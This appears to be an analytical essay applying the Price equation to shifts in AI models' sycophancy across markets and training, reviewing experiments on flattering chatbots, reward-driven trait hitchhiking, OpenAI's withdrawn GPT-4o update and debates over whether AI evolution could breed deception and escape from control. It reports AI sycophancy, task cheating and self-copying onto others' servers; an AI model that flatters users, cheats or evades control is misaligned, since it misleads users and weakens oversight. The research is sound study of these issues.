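Knowing how much the unseen scores changed helps more than knowing their level. If we had good evidence that the unseen mean moved by no more than 5 points, the overall change would be between −5.1 and −1.1. A developer could supply this evidence by publishing one test result for its whole app at each date, without revealing how much each version was used.

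Consumer apps and OpenRouter differ so much in their models and tasks that there is little reason to assume unseen use resembles the use we can see. Making that assumption is a common shortcut, but here it would reduce the range to a single figure, −5.2, that looks more precise than it is.

### How many test conversations are enough?

A trait score based on a sample of test conversations would come out slightly differently if we ran the test again. The standard error is the typical size of this difference. For a score p, expressed as a fraction, based on n independent conversations, it is:

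√(p(1 − p)/n)

The within-lineage term in the four-lineage market is 0.40 × (−6) + 0.35 × 2 = −1.7. It depends on four scores, 20 and 14 for lineage A and 10 and 12 for lineage B. To find its variance, the square of its standard error, we add the variances of the two scores for each lineage, multiply by the square of the lineage's later share, and add the results. With 500 conversations per score, and with scores in percentage points, this is:

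0.40² × (20 × 80 + 14 × 86)/500 + 0.35² × (10 × 90 + 12 × 88)/500 = 1.38

The square root, about 1.2, is the standard error. We calculate the other standard errors in the table the same way. The table uses the entry and exit terms of Foster and colleagues. Here we treat the usage shares as exact.

| Term | Estimate | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | −0.55 | 0.16 | −0.87 to −0.23 |
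| Within-lineage | −1.7 | 1.2 | −4.0 to +0.6 |
| Entry | −0.75 | 0.49 | −1.7 to +0.2 |
| Exit | −2.2 | 0.38 | −2.9 to −1.5 |
| Total | −5.2 | 1.4 | −7.9 to −2.5 |

The test is large enough to show that the mean fell, but too small to show that developers improved the continuing lineages. The sorting term is much more precise than the within-lineage term because it multiplies the scores by small changes in share rather than by whole shares.

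The standard error falls with the square root of the number of conversations, so halving it takes four times as many conversations. Reducing the error in the within-lineage term from 1.2 to 0.3 points takes about 7,600 conversations per score, or roughly 30,000 for the four scores. With 60 conversations per score, the error would be 3.4 points, twice the size of the term.

These figures assume that every conversation is independent. Repeating the same 60 questions would measure a model's answers to them precisely but reveal little about its answers to other questions. However, giving two versions the same questions can reduce the error in the difference between them, because questions that are hard for one are often hard for the other. Analysts can estimate both effects by resampling whole questions instead of single replies.

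Treating shares as exact is reasonable for a platform's full token counts, but less so for shares by task, which OpenRouter estimates by scaling up a sample. A standard error also leaves out the judge's bias, which doesn't shrink as we run more conversations.

### A first decomposition

A decomposition for one platform, one trait and a few large families is possible now if someone runs the test. The two top tens contain 16 different models. Testing each model with 500 conversations would take 8,000 conversations in total, and testing each with 7,600 would take about 122,000. Any models that suppliers have already withdrawn would need a range instead of a score.

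The analyst should calculate monthly shares from OpenRouter's dataset instead of its top-ten lists. OpenRouter separately counts variants of the same model, such as free and paid ones. If the variants share weights and settings, the analyst should add their tokens together before calculating shares.

An analyst could also roughly adjust for task mix, because the dataset gives weekly token estimates for categories such as programming, role-play, health and finance. They could test each model on tasks from two or three categories, then use the results and the token estimates to apply the two-level equation. But OpenRouter doesn't let users break the data down by category and request length together, so we can't check whether a few very long requests account for most of a category's tokens.

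A decomposition of the whole market needs records that only developers hold:

- use of each version in consumer apps and through companies' own APIs
- how often a router chose each model
- how the task mix differed between versions
- the dates of unannounced updates and changes to system prompts
- how much use the supplier moved when it withdrew a model

Without these records, outsiders can test a new consumer model on its release day but can't say how much its behaviour affected the average.

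### The smallest useful disclosure

Developers could make the calculation possible without releasing any user conversations. They would need to publish each model version's monthly share of conversations in each product, broken down by task, and keep an archive of trait scores and the test replies that were scored. The task categories could be broad, as long as every company used the same ones and included an "other" category.

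Shares within one company are enough to split the change in that company's own average. To combine companies, we also need each company's total number of conversations. A company that considers its total confidential could give it to an auditor or a statistical office, which would publish only the market shares.

Rounding the shares would protect some commercial detail with little loss of accuracy. Suppose a company has ten versions whose scores are all within 20 points of each other, and it rounds their shares to whole percentages that still add up to 100. The rounding can then change the mean score by at most half a point at each date.

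OpenRouter already publishes most of the usage data needed for this disclosure for its own platform. The disclosure would also need trait scores for the model versions in that dataset, which outside testers could supply. For ChatGPT and other consumer apps, the usage data is missing.

### What to report with any result

Anyone who publishes a split of this kind should report:

- the platform, dates and unit of use
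- the rule for assigning versions to lineages, and the result under at least one other rule
- the percentage of use with a score at each date, and bounds for the rest
- the formula, and every term in trait-score points, with task mix and forced migration on separate lines
- the test, judge, system prompt and number of conversations per score
- a standard error for each term
- the full table of shares and scores, so that others can repeat the calculation

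## Testing whether users choose models for the trait

A negative sorting term for sycophancy shows that use moved towards less sycophantic lineages, but not that anyone wanted a less sycophantic model. Those models may have been cheaper or better at programming, or a phone maker may have signed a deal that made one of them the default assistant. Anything that affects growth and is correlated with a trait can produce a sorting term for that trait.

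The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a thing from selection *for* a property. His example is a toy that sorts balls by size, so that only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so there is selection of green balls. But the selection is for small size, not for colour, because a large green ball would stay at the top.

The same can happen with AI. In this hypothetical market, four model lineages each start with a quarter of all use, and their growth depends only on price.

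| | Price per million tokens | Trait score | Relative growth | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage 1 | $1 | 10 | 1.4 | 35% |
| Lineage 2 | $3 | 10 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Lineage 3 | $3 | 30 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Lineage 4 | $5 | 30 | 0.6 | 15% |

The mean sycophancy score falls from 20 to 18, so the sorting term is −2. Lineages 2 and 3 differ by 20 points in sycophancy, but they cost the same and grew equally. Users selected for low price, and sycophancy fell as a by-product. If next year's cheapest model is sycophantic, sorting will raise the mean instead.

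### A market that selected for short answers

An experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) produced this kind of by-product. Each simulated market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In every round, the agents all had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

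Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token an agent wrote cost one unit. Agents that went bankrupt left the market, and Claude replaced each one by writing a variation on the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rules or how well they had done, so they couldn't tailor their answers to the rules.

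In a neutral condition without payments, two randomly chosen agents left each round and randomly chosen parents supplied the new prompts. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round → last | Tokens per answer, first round → last |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

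Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though its rules didn't reward wrong answers. One late prompt from this market began "You are a silent calculator". Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and made fewer mistakes. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, so selecting for short answers also selected inaccurate agents.

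The neutral condition matters because rewriting prompts may change behaviour without any selection. Accuracy rose by 29 points there, although this was not statistically significant with only ten runs. Compared with the neutral condition, the fines raised final accuracy by 27 points, less than the 57-point rise between the first and last rounds. Token use also rose in the market with fines, but its final level was not clearly different from the neutral one (p = 0.21). Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute only the other three changes to selection.

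Real customers would probably abandon a calculator that was wrong 90% of the time. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that poor performers are less likely to succeed where someone checks the work, but in many fields nobody does. Sycophancy could plausibly be this kind of side effect, because users may not realise that a flattering answer is one-sided.

### What the terms mean if we want causes

Okasha and Otsuka (2020) argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only if we assume a causal model, which states what affects what. Growth and sycophancy could covary because users respond to sycophancy, or because the two share a common cause. For example, a wealthy developer might advertise heavily and also train its models for longer on users' ratings.

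They also raise a second problem, which remains even if we only want to know how much difference users' moves made, not why they moved. It appears in the two-family market used to derive the equation, where the mean fell from 16 to 13, with −1 from sorting and −2 from change within lineages.

If the developers had made the same changes but no use had moved between the families, the mean would have fallen to 13.2 instead of 13. On this comparison, the movement of use lowered the mean by only 0.2 points. If use had moved but the developers had changed nothing, the mean would have been 15, so the developers' changes lowered it by 2 points. These two effects add up to −2.2, while the total change was −3.

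The sorting term is larger than 0.2 because it is calculated from the original 10-point gap between the scores of A and B. By the later date the developers had narrowed that gap to 2 points, so it mattered much less which family people used. The 0.8-point difference is the cross term that Foster and colleagues report separately. The two effects add up to the total only if growth is uncorrelated with the change in score.

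Even the figure of −0.2 rests on the assumption that the developers would have made the same changes if no users had moved. Okasha and Otsuka find the equivalent assumption realistic in biology, where the number of offspring an animal has doesn't alter the genes it passes on. It is much less safe for AI, because a company that is losing users may retrain its model to win them back. In that case, part of the within-lineage term is an effect of users' choices.

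Dividing sorting into movement between companies and movement between each company's models can mislead in a similar way. In Okasha and Otsuka's example, a herd of fast deer does better than a herd of slow ones even if speed helps only the individual deer that has it. Likewise, a company with less sycophantic models could gain share even if its customers compared individual models and ignored who made them.

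### When a straight line misleads

Matthijs van Veelen, one of the critics behind the football comparison, has a more specific objection to causal readings. When the covariance is written as slope times variance, the slope may not measure the trait's effect on growth, because it comes from fitting a straight line and the true relationship may be curved.

van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, generalises the equation so that we can use other shapes. For a curve with a squared term, in the notation used here, it becomes:

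Cov(w, z) = b₁Var(z) + b₂Cov(z, z²)

The coefficients b₁ and b₂ come from fitting growth to the trait score and its square. Leaving out the squared term gives the usual version. Both versions are identities, so both reproduce the observed change exactly, even if one describes the relationship badly.

Van Veelen simulated a population of 27,500 parents in which the expected number of offspring rose with the square of a genetic score. The true linear coefficient was 0 and the true squared coefficient was 1. The straight-line version of the Price equation gave a linear coefficient of 0.984. The version with a squared term gave a linear coefficient of 0.040 and a squared coefficient of 0.944, both close to the true values. Because the equation balances in both versions, we have to choose between them using standard statistical methods for model selection.

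For AI, the difference would matter if users like some sycophancy but not too much. Suppose three lineages with equal shares score 10, 20 and 30 for sycophancy, and their growth factors are 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9. The slope and the sorting term are both zero, although users clearly prefer the middle lineage. If we left out the most sycophantic lineage, the slope would be +0.03 per point, and we might conclude that users want more sycophancy. If we left out the least sycophantic one instead, the slope would be −0.03. According to van Veelen, a slope that depends on the make-up of the population in this way is a sign that we have fitted the wrong model.

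Complete usage data don't solve this problem. *The Generalized Price Equation* (van Veelen, 2024) gives the example of a genetic disorder so rare that records of every British case over several years would contain only a handful of people. A doctor would know everything about those patients but still couldn't confidently predict what will happen to the next one. OpenRouter's token counts cover all its public traffic, but if ten lineages account for most of it, we have only ten points to fit a line or curve to.

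In 2012, before the generalised equation existed, Frank responded to van Veelen's earlier criticisms by arguing that controversies over approximation and dynamics "have nothing to do with the Price equation itself". In his 2026 article, he adds that the analysis becomes causal when we interpret regression coefficients as effects and choose what to hold fixed in an imagined comparison.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of the dispute suggests, since neither thinks that the identity alone reveals causes. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on van Veelen's article, points out that the generalised version doesn't forecast anything either. For AI, a claim that sycophancy gains or loses users needs a model that the data could contradict.

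### Do people prefer flattering chatbots?

The most direct evidence on AI comes from the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions, and they talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before about two thirds of the decisions. The experiment randomly varied whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and whether it had the baseline prompt or the one that made it more sycophantic.

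After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. They knew the chatbots might differ in style but not which model or prompt they had just used. One of these choices took effect for a randomly selected 1% of participants, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. On average, participants chose the same chatbot 65% of the time.

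| Effect on | More sycophantic prompt, compared with baseline | GPT-5.2, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |
| Usefulness, on a five-point scale | −0.06 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, on a five-point scale | −0.03 | +0.12 |

The estimate of −1.5 points is only weakly significant (p < 0.10), with a 95% range from about −3.1 to +0.1. This is fairly good evidence against a strong demand for extra sycophancy, and weak evidence that people avoid it. The preference for the newer model is much clearer and nearly four times as large.

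We can use these figures to predict the sign of a sorting term. The more sycophantic prompt raised the share of considerations that supported the user's leaning by 15.3 points, from 62.0% to 77.3%. Suppose two lineages differ by that much but are otherwise identical, and each has half of all use. If everyone who wants a different chatbot switches to the other lineage, a net 0.75% of use moves to the less sycophantic one, and the sorting term is about −0.11 points.

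Now suppose the more sycophantic lineage is also more appealing in other ways, by the same margin as GPT-5.2 was over GPT-4o. If the two effects add, about 2% of use moves to that lineage and the sorting term is +0.31, so sycophancy rises even though users slightly dislike it. In a real market, the sign of the term will probably depend less on whether users like sycophancy than on which lineages are better in other ways.

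Other experiments have found that people do prefer sycophantic chatbots. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people discuss a personal matter with three unlabelled chatbots in random order: one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

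Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, also report that people clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally. They compared a sycophantic model with one designed to avoid sycophancy.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The baseline chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was already sycophantic, like every model in their market comparison, so they tested whether people wanted more sycophancy. They suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best, and caution that their result doesn't show that people dislike sycophancy as such. The other two experiments compared sycophancy with no sycophancy. All three results would fit if users most prefer a level somewhere between a neutral chatbot and a very sycophantic one.

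The subject of the conversation may matter too. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly asked about economic choices, such as how to invest money or how much to share, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked about personal dilemmas. The sorting term could therefore be slightly negative for financial advice and positive for relationship advice. This is another reason to calculate it separately for each task.

Users can also select for a trait without switching lineages. If people choose a warmer personality in an app's settings, the equation counts the result as within-lineage change, as it does when developers select among variants during training. The sorting term could therefore be near zero even if users want warmth.

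### Regression on several traits

The weakest useful test needs only the kind of data that a decomposition already uses. We regress relative growth on sycophancy, price and other features together, rather than on sycophancy alone, and weight each lineage by its earlier use. Each coefficient estimates how growth varies with one feature when the others stay the same. The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published this method in 1983 for cases where natural selection acts on several correlated traits at once.

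With two features, sycophancy z and price p, the sorting term divides into two parts:

Sorting term = b_z Var(z) + b_p Cov(z, p)

The first part measures selection for sycophancy, if the statistical model is right. The second measures the by-product of selection on price. Van Veelen's 2024 paper gives the same formula for two sets of genes, along with versions that add an interaction between them.

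In the four-lineage market at the start of this section, b_z is zero and the whole sorting term comes from price. Now suppose that users also like sycophancy, and that each point above or below the mean of 20 adds or subtracts 0.01 of relative growth. The four lineages then have relative growth of 1.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.7, and the mean sycophancy score falls from 20 to 19. The regression gives:

0.01 × 100 + (−0.2) × 10 = +1 − 2 = −1

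Users like sycophancy, but the sorting term alone would lead us to think they avoid it. If they liked it twice as much, the two parts would cancel and the sorting term would be zero. Okasha and Otsuka warn about this case, in which real selection on a trait leaves no covariance.

Sycophancy may need more than one score. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports almost no correlation between overall sycophancy and people's intention to use a chatbot. But two components of sycophancy did correlate with that intention, obsequiousness at about −0.2 and excitement at about +0.3. An analyst who used only the overall score would conclude that sycophancy doesn't affect people's intention to use a chatbot, when these components may have opposite effects.

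Choosing the other features is harder. Candidates include capability, speed, default placement and the existence of a free version, but a regression with eight features and twenty lineages would mostly fit noise. Adding months helps less than it seems to, because a lineage's data for May is not independent of its data for April. We should also leave out features through which sycophancy might attract users. If flattery attracts users by making them more satisfied, holding satisfaction constant would hide the effect.

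A regression across models can understate how much price affects users' choices, because expensive models are often better and their quality attracts users despite the price. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price went with only about 0.5–0.7% more use. On that trend, a model at half the price would have just 4% or 5% more use, so price could hardly explain a large sorting term. But if one model became cheaper and stayed the same in every other way, its use might rise far more than the trend implies.

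### Changes in price and defaults

We can learn more from cases where a developer changes only the price of a version. Its capability and sycophancy stay the same, so a sudden jump in use is probably due to the price. Comparing its use with that of similar models whose prices did not change helps to rule out a general rise in demand.

This gives a better estimate of the price coefficient. If we estimated it at −0.2 from price cuts in the four-lineage market, we would expect price to contribute −2 points to the sorting term. The actual term in the second version was −1, so something else must have contributed +1. That could be a preference for sycophancy or for another feature correlated with it.

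The data for such a study exist. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) collected 16,584 daily observations of price and usage for 249 models from OpenRouter's model pages to study how users substitute one model for another. The pages also list each model's uptime and the apps that use it most. Uptime matters because software developers can name a fallback model for OpenRouter to use when their first choice is unavailable, so an outage can move use between lineages without anyone making a new choice.

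Changes of default model provide a more direct test of whether users respond to the trait. Suppose an employer replaces its default assistant because a contract has ended. Its staff receive the new model for reasons unrelated to sycophancy, and we can count how many switch back or stop using it. If many employers did this, we could check whether staff abandoned the replacement more often when it was more sycophantic. The replacements would still differ in other ways, so we would also need to measure their capability.

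The ideal event for this test would change a model's sycophancy and nothing else. OpenAI's withdrawal of the overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 comes close, but public criticism of the update may have affected use as much as the flattery did.

### Randomising the model

The strongest test assigns models to users at random. A developer could randomly split users into two groups, give both the same weights but use a system prompt that makes the model more sycophantic for one group, and compare how many people in each group still use the product months later. Price, capability and brand would be the same for both groups, so any difference beyond chance would come from the prompt. Researchers should check that the prompt changed sycophancy without also making answers longer or less accurate.

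Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is a small version of this test, but its conversations lasted only minutes, and preferences may take longer to form. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either talked to a chatbot every other day for three weeks or had no chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks passed, and the increase was steeper than among those given a neutral one. A one-day test would miss these changes.

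The effect on use may be small, so the groups need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in retention from 65% to 63.5%, a developer would need about 16,000 users in each group. That is expensive for academics but easy for a company like OpenAI, which had 900 million weekly ChatGPT users by February 2026.

Making a product more sycophantic for a test raises an ethical problem. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A developer could avoid this problem by comparing its current model with a less sycophantic one. The test would need more than two levels of sycophancy to show whether users' preference peaks at an intermediate level.

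A randomised test of one product estimates how users respond to sycophancy when everything else is equal. To find how much of a whole market's sorting term this response explains, we multiply it by the variance of sycophancy across the market. If the result is −0.1 points and the observed sorting term is −2 points, nearly all of the movement towards less sycophantic models happened for other reasons.

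## What the split can show about Darwinian accounts of AI

Some biologists and AI researchers expect AI systems to evolve by natural selection and become selfish and hard to control, much as pests and parasites do. Others reply that people breed AI as they breed dogs. The Price equation comes from evolutionary biology, but its sorting term cannot settle this disagreement, because a large value does not favour the first view, nor a small value the second. The split can still help to test some narrower claims.

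### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two scenarios in the abstract, which The Living Library reprints. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystems, even among very simple systems.

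*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that the breeder scenario isn't reassuring either. Farmers bred animals for traits that don't affect our ability to control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. The paper warns that this selection will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks that today's AI is domesticated. He made the case in the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which he later condensed into a letter that PNAS published in July. He argues that companies, regulators and consumers all want obedient, helpful systems, and that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. Müller and colleagues had objected that many people now copy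 and modify openly available models, each with different aims, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that medieval crop breeding also involved thousands of farmers with different aims.

Boudry's test is who controls reproduction. A Human Progress essay on the same theme, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, counts house cats as only partly domesticated because most roam unsupervised. Open-weight models may be similar, since their developers can't control what others do with the copies.

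Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. In a second essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but he points out that dog breeders also worked for millennia without knowing any genetics.

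### What share of sorting would each side expect?

Neither side gives a figure for the split, and we can't derive one from their arguments. The domestication view is compatible with any split, because Boudry would call it breeding whether customers switched to a more obedient assistant or a company retrained a disobedient one. He does say that AI laboratories respond to apparent deception by retraining their models, which suggests a large within-lineage term for that trait. But his view would hold equally well if deception fell because customers switched to other models.

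An ecosystem scenario should produce a lot of reallocation if each self-copying variant counts as its own lineage. But market data could miss all of it, because an agent that copied itself onto someone else's server would not appear in OpenRouter's token counts. The measured sorting term could then be zero even while an ecosystem grew elsewhere.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks comes closest to implying a large sorting term. According to Boudry, Hendrycks holds that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection. That suggests use would shift towards systems with the favoured traits. But companies can also compete by changing their models, so even this view doesn't require a large sorting term.

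### Selection inside a lineage

A change within a model family can result from selection. In this constructed example, a developer's current model scores 20 for sycophancy. The developer trains four candidates to replace it, which score 16, 20, 24 and 28, and tests them on a small group of users. The users prefer the one that scored 28, so the developer releases it to everyone. The sorting term is zero, and the family's score rises by 8 points.

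We can divide those 8 points by applying the Price equation again, this time to the candidates:

Δz = (C − z) + Cov(v, c)

Here c is a candidate's score and C is the average of the four scores. Each candidate starts with a weight of a quarter, so its relative growth, v, is 4 for the winner and 0 for the others. The candidates average 22, so training them contributed +2 points. Choosing among them contributed the covariance, which is 28 − 22 = +6 points. Selection by users therefore produced three quarters of the change, although the market-level split counts all of it as change within the lineage.

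Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the equation at a still lower level, to a model's individual replies. They study reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to each prompt, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The population consists of every possible pair of prompt and reply, and a pair's probability takes the place of usage share. The equation becomes:

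ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

T is the model's average trait score, s is the score of one reply, and ω is the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before the step. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the average of ω is 1, so we don't need to divide by average growth.

The table shows a constructed case in which a user suggests a wrong answer.

| Reply | Trait score, s | Probability before | Probability after | ω |
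|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the suggested answer | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Gives another answer | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.57 |

The trait level rises by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, and the covariance is also 0.3. The other term in the Price equation is zero because a sycophantic reply is equally sycophantic whichever version of the model writes it, so the whole change at this level is due to selection.

Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhikers" for traits that the reward doesn't target but that rise or fall along with rewarded replies. They compare these traits with the results of a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, in which Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

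They first tested the idea on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, which was small enough for them to calculate every term exactly. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated.

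The main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions after reading a hint that said another person had suggested one of the answers. Training rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a sixth condition had no hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight replies to each.

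To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. They compared how often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. A model that ignored hints would choose the answer equally often in both cases.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training. This makes sense because the example question has four options, so a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess. Following hints that are right half the time is an easy way for a weak model to earn rewards.

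The researchers estimated the selection term by sampling replies from the model before each update and calculating how much more or less likely the updated model was to give the same replies. The sum of these estimates over training came within 3.3 percentage points of the change measured from separate replies. This is good evidence that sampling can recover the terms for a real language model, but it doesn't test the equation, which is true by definition.

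A second experiment tracked features inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, over 20 steps of training on arithmetic word problems. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. A feature's meaning can shift as the model changes, which would make the second term of the equation hard to interpret. The researchers avoided this by freezing the layers they measured, but they say this may be impractical in real training.

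A small sorting term does not refute a Darwinian account, as the hint experiment shows. The model became sycophantic through selection among its replies, without any family gaining or losing users. A selection term that accounts for the whole change also doesn't show that AI training is Darwinian, because with fixed reply scores, any change to a model counts entirely as selection. This would be true even if a programmer made the model follow hints by rewriting its system prompt, provided that the model could already have given each reply.

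Reinforcement learning is a form of selection because the reward for a reply affects how often the model gives similar replies later. Boudry could accept this without changing his conclusion. In *What Does AI Want?*, he quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler's point that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". On this view, selection can change what a model does without giving the model any stake in surviving.

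Still, the experiment should worry people who find domestication reassuring. The trainers controlled everything and rewarded exactly the answers they wanted, but they also produced a trait they had not asked for. The experiment used a very small model and an artificial task, so we can't infer how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

### How users changed GPT-4o without leaving it

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows several levels of selection in one product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

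OpenAI then tried the finished model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It went ahead because of the users' response. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

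| Stage | How users affected the model | What they selected among |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Their ratings formed part of the reward | Replies |
| Trial before release | Their preferences and usage favoured the update | Candidate versions |
| After release | Their feedback helped to reveal the problem | The new version and the old one |

None of these stages required anyone to leave ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If ChatGPT's default model is one lineage, the split shows sycophancy rising and then falling within that lineage, with no sorting between families. We can't tell how much of the rise came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment.

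This episode can support both sides of the dispute. The company noticed an unwanted trait and removed it within days, as a breeder would. But it had already released the model to hundreds of millions of people, because the tests it used to judge the model didn't measure that trait. This failure is close to Müller and colleagues' warning about judging AI by its behaviour.

Users can also change a product through their everyday habits. In January 2026 OpenAI lowered the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The model's name didn't change, and nobody had to choose a different model.

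OpenAI's final removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, despite a second wave of protest, shows the limits of users' power. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.2 had extra guardrails to discourage the kind of relationships some users had formed with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's agreeable manner may have helped it survive for a few months, but OpenAI still decided when to remove it.

### Competition that moves no users

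Developers may change a model because they expect to lose users, even if few have left yet. At the start of December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. It was still the most popular chatbot, with 800 million users a week, but Google's Gemini was catching up, with 650 million a month. Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and better personalised, and to answer a wider range of questions. Fortune (2025) reported that he promised in a memo to release a new reasoning model within a week.

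In a hypothetical example, two companies each have half the market, and their models cheat on 10% and 20% of tasks, so the mean is 15%. If the worse model stayed the same, a tenth of all use would move to its rival, and sorting would lower the mean by 1 point. The worse model's developer foresees this loss and cuts the model's cheating rate to 10%, so no users leave. The sorting term is then zero, and the within-lineage term is −5 points.

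The threat of losing users changed average behaviour five times as much as their departure would have. The shift between model families was zero because competition was strong. To detect the effect of such threats, we would need evidence about why developers acted, such as internal memos, or a comparison of how companies behave with and without strong rivals.

This may not count as Darwinian, though. Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. A company that anticipates what customers will do and redesigns its product is directing the change almost completely.

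### Why fast evolution may leave little sorting

A mathematical model by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, gives another reason not to dismiss evolution when sorting is small. In each generation, the environment is in one of two states, and only individuals that have chosen the right action for that state reproduce. If one state occurs with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose the matching action. A lineage in which a different fraction f choose it loses this much growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale:

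R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p is 0.8 and nearly everyone belongs to a lineage with f fixed at 0.5, which loses 0.193 per generation. A rival lineage with f at 0.8 gains about 21% on it per generation. The rival will typically need about 24 generations to reach half the population if it starts with 1%, and about 48 if it starts with 0.01%.

Lo and Zhao call this Darwinian evolution because each lineage's behaviour is fixed and only the shares change. They compare these fixed lineages with ones that learn and pass on what they have learned, and with ones that also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, learning lineages adapt faster than fixed ones because they don't have to wait for a rare lineage to spread, and those that also test variants adapt fastest.

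In a Price equation applied to these lineages, learning and self-testing would count as within-lineage change, so faster evolution could leave a smaller share of the total change to sorting. Müller and colleagues expect AI systems to inherit acquired traits and to improve by design, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, so a small sorting term could be what their scenario would produce.

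The simulated arithmetic market described earlier shows how sorting can also vanish while selection continues. In the condition that charged agents for tokens, Pilgrim and colleagues traced every agent back to one of 20 founders. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Once the other founders' descendants had gone, a split by founder would have counted all further change as change within one lineage, even though bankruptcies were still removing some of its members and not others.

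### When a large sorting term proves little

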